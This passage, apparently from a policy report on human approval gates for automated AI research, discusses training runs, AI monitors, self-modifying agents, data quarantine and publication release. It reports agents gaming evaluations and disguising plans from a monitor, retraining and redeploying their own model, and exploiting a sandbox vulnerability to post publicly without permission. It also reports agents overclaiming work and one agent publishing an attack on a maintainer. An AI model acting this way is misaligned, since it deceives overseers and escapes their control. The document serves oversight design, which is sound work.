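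Athanor also contains a small version of the loop in which models' outputs become training data. Late in the campaign, the agents had their best models answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer and trained on those answers. The developers suggest also training future research models on the agents' complete transcripts. Permission to run a campaign shouldn't cover that, because the campaign produces a small model that answers test questions, while training on the transcripts could change the agent that runs the next campaign.

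### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A project at Anthropic added a check before each training run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested in 2026 whether agents could correct known faults in how models behave. Alignment research tries to make AI models act as people intend, and the project covered ten ways in which they fail to:

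- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets harmful help
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how the model is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agent began again.

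The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The evaluator then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another would score √(0.81 × 0.25) = 45%, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. An agent's method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

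Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not see results and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work between people and agents.

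Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This result matters more for the design of gates, because one practical reason for keeping people involved is that the research goes better with them. If that stops being true, the only reason left is that someone should be answerable for what gets trained, and a team in a hurry may find that less persuasive.

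### A monitor that checks the method but not the purpose

The monitor in this project is another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. It reads the code itself and approves a method only if the training data contains no benchmark material and does not come from the agent, another frontier model, or a larger model. A second monitor rejects any method whose code differs materially from its paper. Approval applies only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit requires new approval, and the evaluator does not score anything unapproved.

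Approval is tied to the code as strictly as it would be with a signed hash. But the monitor checks for fairness, meaning whether the gain would come from the agent's own method. It doesn't check whether anyone wants the model trained. Like Brain Researcher's critic, it is an AI model, so it can only filter methods within approved limits. The refusal that Chen and colleagues describe comes at the scoring stage, so an agent that skipped the monitor would gain nothing but might already have trained a model.

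After each run, Chen and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had trained or tested the same thing again to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it had written training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so through a repeat that happened to score higher. The rate is low, but it counts only cheating that another Claude model detected, and Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

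### From a winning method to a production model

In the main experiments, winning had no automatic consequence, and the target models were small, open ones. In a test closer to real use, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures together in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could write training data but could not change the training method.

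In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. A weaker model had therefore written data that brought a stronger one close to a released product on this audit. If a pipeline adopted the winning data automatically, one model's outputs would train its successor.

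A near-perfect score on a small model is poor grounds for automatically adopting a training method for a large one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher. On small models, they recovered 97% of the performance that the weak teaching would otherwise have lost, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring it, so this doesn't show that such methods never transfer.

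Side effects can also pass an automatic check. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator disqualified a method if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities. With 200 test questions on following instructions, "clearly" meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on these questions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. Any single drop might be noise, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. A person comparing the ten results would see this pattern, which a check applied to one model at a time cannot detect.

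Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that rare or new failures may have no benchmark. Using a method in production should therefore require a separate proposal, with its own tests on the model in question. The method's leaderboard position should count only as a reason to consider it.

### An agent that retrained the model it was running on

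The clearest case of an agent changing its own model comes from *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026. Irregular loaded two instances of an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download and modify) from the same checkpoint. One instance ran a coding agent, and the other ran the application that the agent had to maintain.

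The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented, so the model could not have seen it before. The application got 0% of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, but also to training tools and the weights, and it could deploy a new model.

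The agent decided that the shared model was the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This replaced the model behind both the application and every future instance of the agent. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they completed the whole update less reliably. They proposed it more often when they had the tools and the weights, and less often when the application had an obvious ordinary fix.

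Fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and an engineer with the same access might have done it too, so it would be a mistake to read this as an agent trying to improve itself. Irregular also built the situation to make this possible. Still, Irregular showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service that shared the model.

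Training and deployment may each be within an engineer's ordinary permissions, but combining them causes the damage. Irregular recommends controlling whether changing the model is in scope at all, and how someone evaluates and approves the new model. In the hypothetical team of three, moving the "current" tag already needs approval, which would have stopped the new model from entering service. Another easy protection is to run the agent on its own fixed copy of the model, so that fine-tuning the application's model doesn't change the model that later agents run on.

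Some systems change their own weights by design. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, in which a model responds to new information by writing a "self-edit", which can contain training examples and settings for the training run. Further training then applies the self-edit to the model. Because a self-edit is text until something executes it, it could serve as a proposal for a person to review with little change. However, a model that adapts to every new input would produce far more self-edits than anyone could read. A team could let the edits change a temporary copy of the model, delete that copy after the task, and require a person's approval before any edit becomes permanent.

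No approval granted inside the pipeline should let an agent edit its evaluator. Even agents without that access found ways around the test in Anthropic's April experiment. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the code to get the answer the model was supposed to predict. Anthropic detected and disqualified both, and concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with and people to inspect both their methods and their results.

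### Parent records for checkpoints

When someone discovers a flaw in a model, the team needs to know which other models inherited it. A parent record lists the checkpoints and data that each checkpoint came from. Athanor keeps a parent record that also includes each checkpoint's code, so a reader can trace any score back through each training stage to the base model.

A model's ancestry quickly becomes complicated. The winning model in Athanor had 22 evaluated ancestors, and of the 32 checkpoints that the agents evaluated after hour 84, 28 contained training by all four agents. If one agent had used bad data early on, the team would have had to distrust every checkpoint unless it had a record of their ancestry. With that record, it could identify the four late checkpoints that might be unaffected, and any clean earlier ones, provided that nobody had deleted them to save disk space.

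The record also has to show when one model's output was used to train another. Suppose the hypothetical team's labelling agent ran on model 41 for a month, and the team then finds that model 41 mislabels sarcasm. Models 43 and 44 started from other weights, but they trained on those labels and may have the same fault. A record of weights alone would not show this link. For each dataset, the entry should name the model that wrote or labelled it. The entry should also give the evaluator version and the approval for the run, so that a missing approval appears as an empty field.

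The executor should write the record when it starts the job, since it supplies the job's files. If the job can read nothing else, the resulting model can't have an unrecorded parent.

### Quarantine for data that agents write

Text written by agents should go into a store that ordinary training jobs cannot read, and it should leave that store only when a person approves its use for a named model. A person then has to approve any output before it becomes training data, including transcripts and saved answers that nobody originally intended for training.

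The more data there is, the less closely a person can inspect it. At 30 seconds each, the 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 produced would take 20 hours to read. A set of 300,000 examples, about the number of preference pairs in the published Tülu 3 recipe, would take 2,500 hours. For large sets, a reviewer can read a sample, and the team can train a disposable model on the data to see what changes. Reading alone isn't enough even for small sets because, as Irregular warns, harmless-looking examples can have effects nobody foresees.

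A rule that covers only the team's own agents would miss most machine-written text. Athanor forbade its agents from calling a stronger model as a teacher, yet 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture came from a collection of reasoning examples that another group had generated with a stronger model. The agents carefully checked the format and length of their data but rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noted that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter, but never ran it.

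In a campaign like Athanor's, where models constantly train on their own answers, it makes more sense to treat the whole workspace as quarantined, because quarantine inside it would be far too slow. Agents can then train disposable models on anything they write, but a model or dataset needs approval to leave the workspace.

### Separate approval for scaling up

Results from a small training run can inform the decision about a larger one, but the larger run should need its own approval, however well the small one went. OpenAI, for example, is currently keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it uses smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

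The request to scale up should include fresh measurements, because the score that prompted it is probably too high. Athanor's agents retested 23 of their best checkpoints, and for 19 the first score was higher than the average of its later scores. The typical difference was only 0.4 points, but some searches are much noisier than this one.

Compute is an incomplete measure of scale. Athanor's agents made some of their largest late gains by merging models, which means averaging their weights and takes very little compute. The best score was 61.7 without merging across agents and 65.5 with it. A rule based on GPU-hours would let such a merged model through. So the team should require approval when a run exceeds a set size, and also before any new weights, however little compute they took to produce, serve people or programs outside the workspace.

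### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI's September statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems describes current practice. It doesn't specify who decides or how large a run must be to count as scaling. The company has shown that it will stop training, most visibly when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer.

The same post gives an example of a gate that covers only some models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models for this kind of training fell by 59.2%, but other models' share rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore mostly shifted training to other models instead of reducing it, which is reasonable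 if those models are safer.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies already use models to improve models in many unremarkable ways, and that the danger lies in a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. To prevent this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits", a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future ones.

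A waiting period is a fixed rule, so it counts as a gate, but this one opens automatically after 14 days, without requiring anyone to examine the model or approve its use. It would protect much more if the model stayed out of research until the 14 days had passed and a named person had approved it. A wait that covers only capabilities research may also leave a large gap, because alignment research, such as Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, changes a future model's weights too.

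People at Anthropic also decided to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

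*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much these measures would slow AI development. In the group's model, a 14-day wait that stayed in force would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and an immediate pause in AI research, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about speed, and both views are compatible with requiring a person's decision before one model trains another.

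### The 2024 red line and the meaning of approval

In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from several countries, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear.

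The 2026 experiments show how unclear they are. People approved Athanor's campaign but none of its 500 jobs, and they gave no research advice. If building the environment and replacing lost machines count as assistance, almost any automated laboratory complies with the rule. If they don't, four agents crossed the red line with a small model that endangers nobody. Irregular's agent crossed it under any interpretation, while repairing a query translator.

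Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants to set out two capability thresholds. A company reaches the first when its agents automate most internal research and engineering, meaning that giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. Nobody has published that comparison, but Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show AI at least collaborating on more than 90% of its research and development work, which suggests that the company is near or past this threshold.

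The second threshold is a good deal higher. Agents reach it when they can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper recommends two measures before each threshold:

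1. **Before agents automate most research:** developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe.
2. **Also before that point:** developers can detect internal agents seriously misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. **Before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities:** developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
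4. **Also before that point:** developers have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The recommendation on understanding comes closest to a test of whether a person has really approved a training run. Someone who signs for a run without knowing what data it uses has approved only the spending. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust those systems. By that standard, the Opus 4.8 monitor is acceptable for 30-minute experiments on small models but not for a production model.

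As a usable minimum, a named person with the power to refuse would approve a training run before it starts, for a specified model, dataset, amount of compute and intended use. One approval can cover many runs within a campaign, but it should never cover the step from a disposable model to one that people or other agents rely on.

### Laws on using models inside a company

Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, but these loops can run for months before any release. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British government institutes that test AI models had no way to track models that companies used internally for research.

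California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send summaries of those assessments to a state agency. It does not require a person to approve individual training runs.

Amodei's proposals for federal law would reach further, requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and letting the government block either step if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that such a law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly on their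 progress towards recursive self-improvement, and plans to keep publishing such reports whether or not this becomes law. Even if the government could block dangerous runs, companies would still make the routine decisions, such as whether to run a fine-tuning job proposed by an agent.

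## Holding results back until a person approves publication

Publication needs its own approval, even when people have already approved the experiments behind it. A team can delete a model that only its own members have used, but it can't take back a paper that other people have read.

### What counts as publishing

An approval gate works best with a broad definition of publishing, one that counts anything an agent puts where someone outside the team can read it. This includes preprints (papers released before peer review), conference submissions, code in public repositories, released model weights, and comments on other people's projects.

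A person has to approve a conference paper before an agent uploads it, because the draft can become public without further action once the submission deadline passes. Submissions seem provisional, so this risk is easy to overlook. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, deletes a paper only if the authors withdraw it before the deadline. If they withdraw it later, the paper stays on a public website and the conference immediately adds their names.

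Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who had no say in it, starting with reviewers. ICLR's 2026 conference drew 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, or almost four reviews per paper, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The organisers of a track at NeurIPS (2026), another leading conference, objected that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work". Errors that reviewers miss then reach readers. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) mentions hundreds of invented references in more than 50 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. A release can also harm people by misusing their names. *AICID* (2026) cites a case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without that person's knowledge.

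### FARS, from topic to paper

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a "fully automated research system" that took AI research from a topic to a finished paper with no human intervention. Its agents had a cluster of 160 GPUs. The first public run lasted 417 hours, cost about $186,000 and produced 166 papers, or one every two and a half hours at about $1,120 each. Each paper passed through four stages:

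1. **Ideation.** People supplied nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, and let the system explore beyond them. A lead agent read papers and code, then drafted a proposal around one hypothesis. Other agents criticised it and decided whether to accept, revise or reject it.
2. **Planning.** An agent turned the proposal into a machine-readable list of experiments, and a program checked its format and order.
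3. **Experiment.** A program gave the experiment agent one item at a time, and a reviewing agent compared its intended steps with the proposal. After the main experiments, an automated evaluation decided whether the evidence justified further analysis. A failed hypothesis could still become a paper reporting a negative result.
4. **Writing.** One agent decided which claims the evidence supported and linked each to its experiments. Another wrote the paper.

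Automated verdicts moved the work from stage to stage, starting with a review of the proposal. If a proposal kept failing review, the system eventually accepted the best draft available to avoid revising forever, so a weak idea could apparently still reach the GPUs. But each proposal had a fixed compute budget, and the platform started the jobs and reclaimed the machines afterwards, so a wrong verdict mostly wasted a limited amount of GPU time.

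The 166 papers covered 67 topics, and 94 of the papers fell outside the original nine. Tang and colleagues selected 88 volunteer reviewers, of whom 55 delivered 282 usable reviews covering 140 of the papers. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 meant acceptable, the mean rating was 3.17. Just over half the ratings were 0 or 2, 17.7% were 6, and none were higher. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews. The panel wasn't fully independent, since two of the named reviewers co-wrote *FARS*.

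The reviewers could see each paper's code, logs and raw output. In 47 reviews, covering 39 papers, they reported a formal violation of research integrity. Many more described problems that could amount to one, which Tang and colleagues sorted with the help of a language model:

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews that also reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
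| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that the logs contradict or do not contain | 21 | 16 |
| References that do not exist or do not support the claim | 16 | 13 |

These problems got past the system's own writing stage, which had checked citations and compared numbers with the source files. Reviewers reported violations much more often in weak papers, in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a score of 0 but only 2% of those that gave a 6. A quality threshold would therefore remove many of the worst papers, if whoever applies it looks at the code as well as the text.

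### What FARS released and what it held back

All 166 papers went onto a public web page. The system also committed its plans, code, logs and drafts to a public space that it ran itself on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and a live stream showed the run. But before a paper went to arXiv, the field's main preprint server, people checked its facts, citations, safety-relevant claims and agreement with the underlying files, and made sure that a label disclosed its AI origin. Only three papers went to arXiv.

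By the broad definition, FARS published nearly everything automatically, and the approval gate covered only the archive. This is partly defensible because people had chosen the website in advance as a place for unreviewed output. But approving where text may go doesn't control what it contains. The system scanned each commit for leaked passwords and keys, which would not catch a false claim about another group's work.

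One of the three papers also shows a weakness in the human check. The paper had received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer had raised integrity concerns about the underlying files, but the team still posted it in June 2026, two months after the reviews closed. The check could block a paper but not change its experiments, results or claims. The concerns may have been minor or mistaken, but someone should have to record why they didn't prevent release.

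### The workshop paper that passed review

The AI Scientist's script once kept relaunching itself, but Lu and colleagues handled consent much more carefully when they submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited work on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed.

The team first obtained permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and the ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three AI-generated papers after review, whatever their scores, because it didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

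One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold, which the other two papers did not reach. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper. The team withdrew it as planned and later published it in the supplement to its *Nature* article, identified as the AI Scientist's work.

This is modest evidence of quality. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have got in. People had also picked these three from a larger set because they fit the topic, had working code and were formatted correctly. The team itself judged that none of them met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%.

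This plan is a better model for releasing results than FARS. It gave reviewers little extra work, the hosts had agreed to it, and a good score could not lead to publication because the team had decided beforehand to withdraw the paper. The plan would work less well at the main ICLR 2027 conference, where a withdrawn paper stays public.

### Agents that posted without permission

The best-documented case of unapproved publication comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI was testing a long-running model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results as a pull request, a public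 proposal to change a project's code on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then opened pull request 287.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, set one of those records in an experiment by the company Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) compares Opus's 2,930 steps with a "human baseline" of 2,990. OpenAI lists a 2,990-step record among those that cite the pull request, so the human baseline probably also drew on a model's unapproved post.

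The evidence is strong because OpenAI reported the failure against its own interest, and later records publicly cite the pull request. The harm was slight because the method worked, but a false result could have spread just as fast. The case also shows why blocking the network isn't enough. Opening a pull request requires a GitHub login, and OpenAI doesn't explain which one the model used. Without access to a login, the model could not have posted just by escaping the sandbox.

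The facts are less certain in a more harmful case. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project accepts contributions only from people. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, describes the agent as writing and publishing the post autonomously. The AI Incident Database lists a later post in which the operator came forward. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious, calling it an "alleged" agent and noting that people had posed as agents elsewhere. Ars Technica withdrew its own report on the episode because an AI had made up quotes in it. If the operator had given the agent a website and let it write there freely, nobody had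 forbidden the post, and the mistake was to approve publication without limiting the content.

People also skip clearance, so a release gate would be useful even in a laboratory with no AI agents. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) about several cases where a member of a large collaboration posted a paper without going through the collaboration's internal approval.

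### Who answers for AI-written work

Venues differ over how much AI may do, but they hold people responsible for the result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that two bodies that set standards for journals, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, do not accept AI tools as authors and expect people to disclose any use of them. For machine learning, the rules that matter most are these:

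| Venue | What authors may do with AI | What they must do or risk |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Use it, if they check its output | A one-year suspension for clear evidence of unchecked output |
| ICLR 2027 | Use it throughout | Include a section on AI use; risk rejection for a substantial falsehood |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Use it throughout | Describe agents that form an important or unusual part of the method |
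| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Use it in the research, but only for copy-editing in the text | State how they used it; risk rejection without review |
| AISTATS 2026 | Use it under human responsibility | Avoid hidden instructions to reviewers, which count as misconduct |

arXiv's suspension dates from May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained that a paper with obviously unchecked AI output can't be trusted at all. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the chatbot. Research Information gives the penalty as a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. By July, Sigurðsson was describing something more flexible, in which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and only some must first pass peer review, typically for three papers. Aaron Tay,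 a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced the policy in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

arXiv normally holds every co-author who consented to a paper responsible for it. One invented reference from an agent could therefore cost a whole team a year's access, and reviewers described invented or misused references in 16 of the 282 FARS reviews. But the rule mainly catches carelessness. A paper with real references and fabricated results would leave no such obvious trace. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) also reports doubts among research-integrity experts that arXiv can police the rule at scale.

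ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, experimental design, implementing methods and interpreting results, but only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of the paper. Authors must therefore disclose almost all the important work a research agent does. The policy also supplies a sample statement in which authors describe how they reviewed the AI's work and accept responsibility for it.

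NeurIPS has the more lenient rule in its main track, where the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) doesn't require authors to document editing help or basic code assistance. Its position-paper track, for papers that argue a view, was much stricter. The organisers used an AI-text detector and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review. For another 123 papers, they let authors make their case with a version history showing the text before and after AI edits. They used only ten text samples to test how the detector treats different kinds of AI use, so some of the rejections may have been wrong. The organisers expect such version histories to become standard, and a pipeline can produce one far more easily than a person who wrote in a chat window.

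Nobody has yet shown that these rules work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) finds much better evidence that AI policies are spreading than that they change how authors behave. So a team should build its own release procedure, even where a venue doesn't ask for one.

### A release procedure

A release can follow the same process as a computing job. The agent writes a draft and a release proposal, a person signs the exact files, and the executor uploads them. The agent should have no login for arXiv, the conference site, the public code repository or any social network, and its sandbox should also block uploads. Pull request 287 shows why a team needs both restrictions. For code, the agent can work in a private repository while the executor copies approved versions to the public one.

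For the hypothetical team of three, the release record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the paper and the code archive |
| Destination | arXiv, new submission |
| Signed by | A named team member, with the date and time |
| Authors' consent | One confirmation from each listed author |
| Claims | 14 claims, each with its run number and log file |
| Attempts | 112 short runs and one full run; the setting with the lowest error went forward |
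| Label | "An AI agent proposed the method, ran the experiments and drafted the text. A person checked the code and repeated the main result." |
| Open concerns | Only one random seed for the full run; the signer's reason for going ahead |
| Corrections | A contact address and the person who answers it |

The signer should be one of the people the venue would hold responsible, and should have read the paper. This limits how much a team can release. FARS produced almost ten papers a day. If a careful check took three hours, keeping up would require nearly 29 hours of checking a day, or about four people working full time. A team that can't spare that many people should hold the drafts until someone has checked them.

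Tracing each claim to a named log makes the signer's work manageable, because a program can check each number against the log and reject the proposal if the two don't match. This would catch a result that appears nowhere in the logs, but the signer still has to look for unfair comparisons. The number of attempts also matters, because a reader can't judge the best of 112 runs without knowing about the other 111. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 such systems and found that 67% disclosed how many attempts they made and how they chose among them, but only 38% released random seeds or execution records that would let others rerun the work.

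The label should be inside the paper, because people copy files without the surrounding web page. It should also distinguish what the AI did from what people checked. In an unusually open example, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) attributes five papers to "Autonomous Research Agents" and publishes the plans, claims, reviews and code behind them. Readers can tell where the papers came from, but the byline doesn't name anyone who will answer for an error. *AICID* describes the same problem and proposes identifiers for AI authors that could link each author to the person who operates it.

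Honest labels may lower a paper's review scores. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for disclosing AI assistance, but some AI reviewers marked papers down for disclosing that an agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them did when the statement credited AI with all the work. Plagiarism Today reports that a detection company judged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 to be fully AI-generated. Authors therefore have a reason to understate what their agents did. Conferences could hide the label until reviewers have given their scores, but then reviewers wouldn't know to check an agent's paper against its code, as the FARS reviewers did. A better safeguard is to have the executor draft the label from its own logs, so that the signer would have to edit it deliberately to understate the agent's part.

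Teams need to plan how they will correct published results before anything goes wrong, because they usually can't delete them. After OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026, it could withdraw or revise the faulty manuscripts within a day because it knew which work depended on the broken argument. The claims field lets a smaller team do the same. If someone finds a bug in run 412, the team can search the release records for every published claim that relied on that run, post a corrected version and notify the people known to have used the result.

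### Publishing the failures too

The strongest reason to publish everything is that selection misleads readers. All three FARS papers on arXiv had ratings of 6, 6 and 4. Anyone who saw only those would think the system much better than its average rating of 3.17 justifies. Publishing failures can also save other researchers from repeating them. Reviewers praised a paper's detailed analysis of errors or failures in 18.1% of the FARS reviews, and NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, though it sets a high bar.

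Sending every paper to peer reviewers would add substantially to their workload. At the pace of its first run, FARS, a single system on 160 GPUs, would write about 3,500 papers a year. At ICLR's rate of almost four reviews per paper, these would need about 13,600 reviews, equal to 18% of all the reviews at ICLR 2026. Reviewers are already scarce. ICLR's organisers say that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author serving as a reviewer, and that AI lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims those people can't verify. For 2027 they have capped each author at 20 papers, which FARS would reach in about two days, and teams without a qualified reviewer can submit only one paper per author.

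*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) raises the possibility that mass submission could even benefit the sender. If a conference keeps its acceptance rate near 25%, then 2,000 worthless submissions create about 500 extra places, and the sender's serious papers have a better chance of getting one.

These arguments conflict only if publishing means asking for review. FARS largely avoided the conflict by putting its full output on its own site, recruiting volunteers to review it and sending three papers to arXiv. Tang and colleagues released nearly all the reviews alongside the papers, so readers can see which papers have problems. But people and search tools will still find some papers without their reviews, including the 39 in which reviewers reported violations.

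Most failed experiments don't need a paper. A row in a public table can give the settings, the score and a link to the log, with no introduction, citations or broad claims to check. If the executor fills in those fields from its own records, a person can approve the table's format once and let new rows appear automatically, while still approving each paper individually.

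## Giving the approver evidence that does not come only from the agent

An approval gate is only as useful as the evidence the approver sees, and the agent requesting the next run has often written that evidence. If the agent's note reports a gain that never happened, the approver may approve a pointless run even though the proposal describes it accurately.

Agents misreport even simple facts about their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, such as a code repository or a collection of proofs, and report what they had covered. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. Software then checked the record of each agent's actions, counting a file as seen if even one line unique to it had appeared. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had skipped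 at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The 80.4% figure is less certain because another language model classified the reports. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file.

Nobody had pressed these agents to mislead, and the result holds whether or not they meant to. An agent's statement on a proposal that "I read all forty logs" is therefore weak evidence. The system's own list of the files the agent opened is much better evidence, and printing it takes almost no effort.

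### InnovationEval

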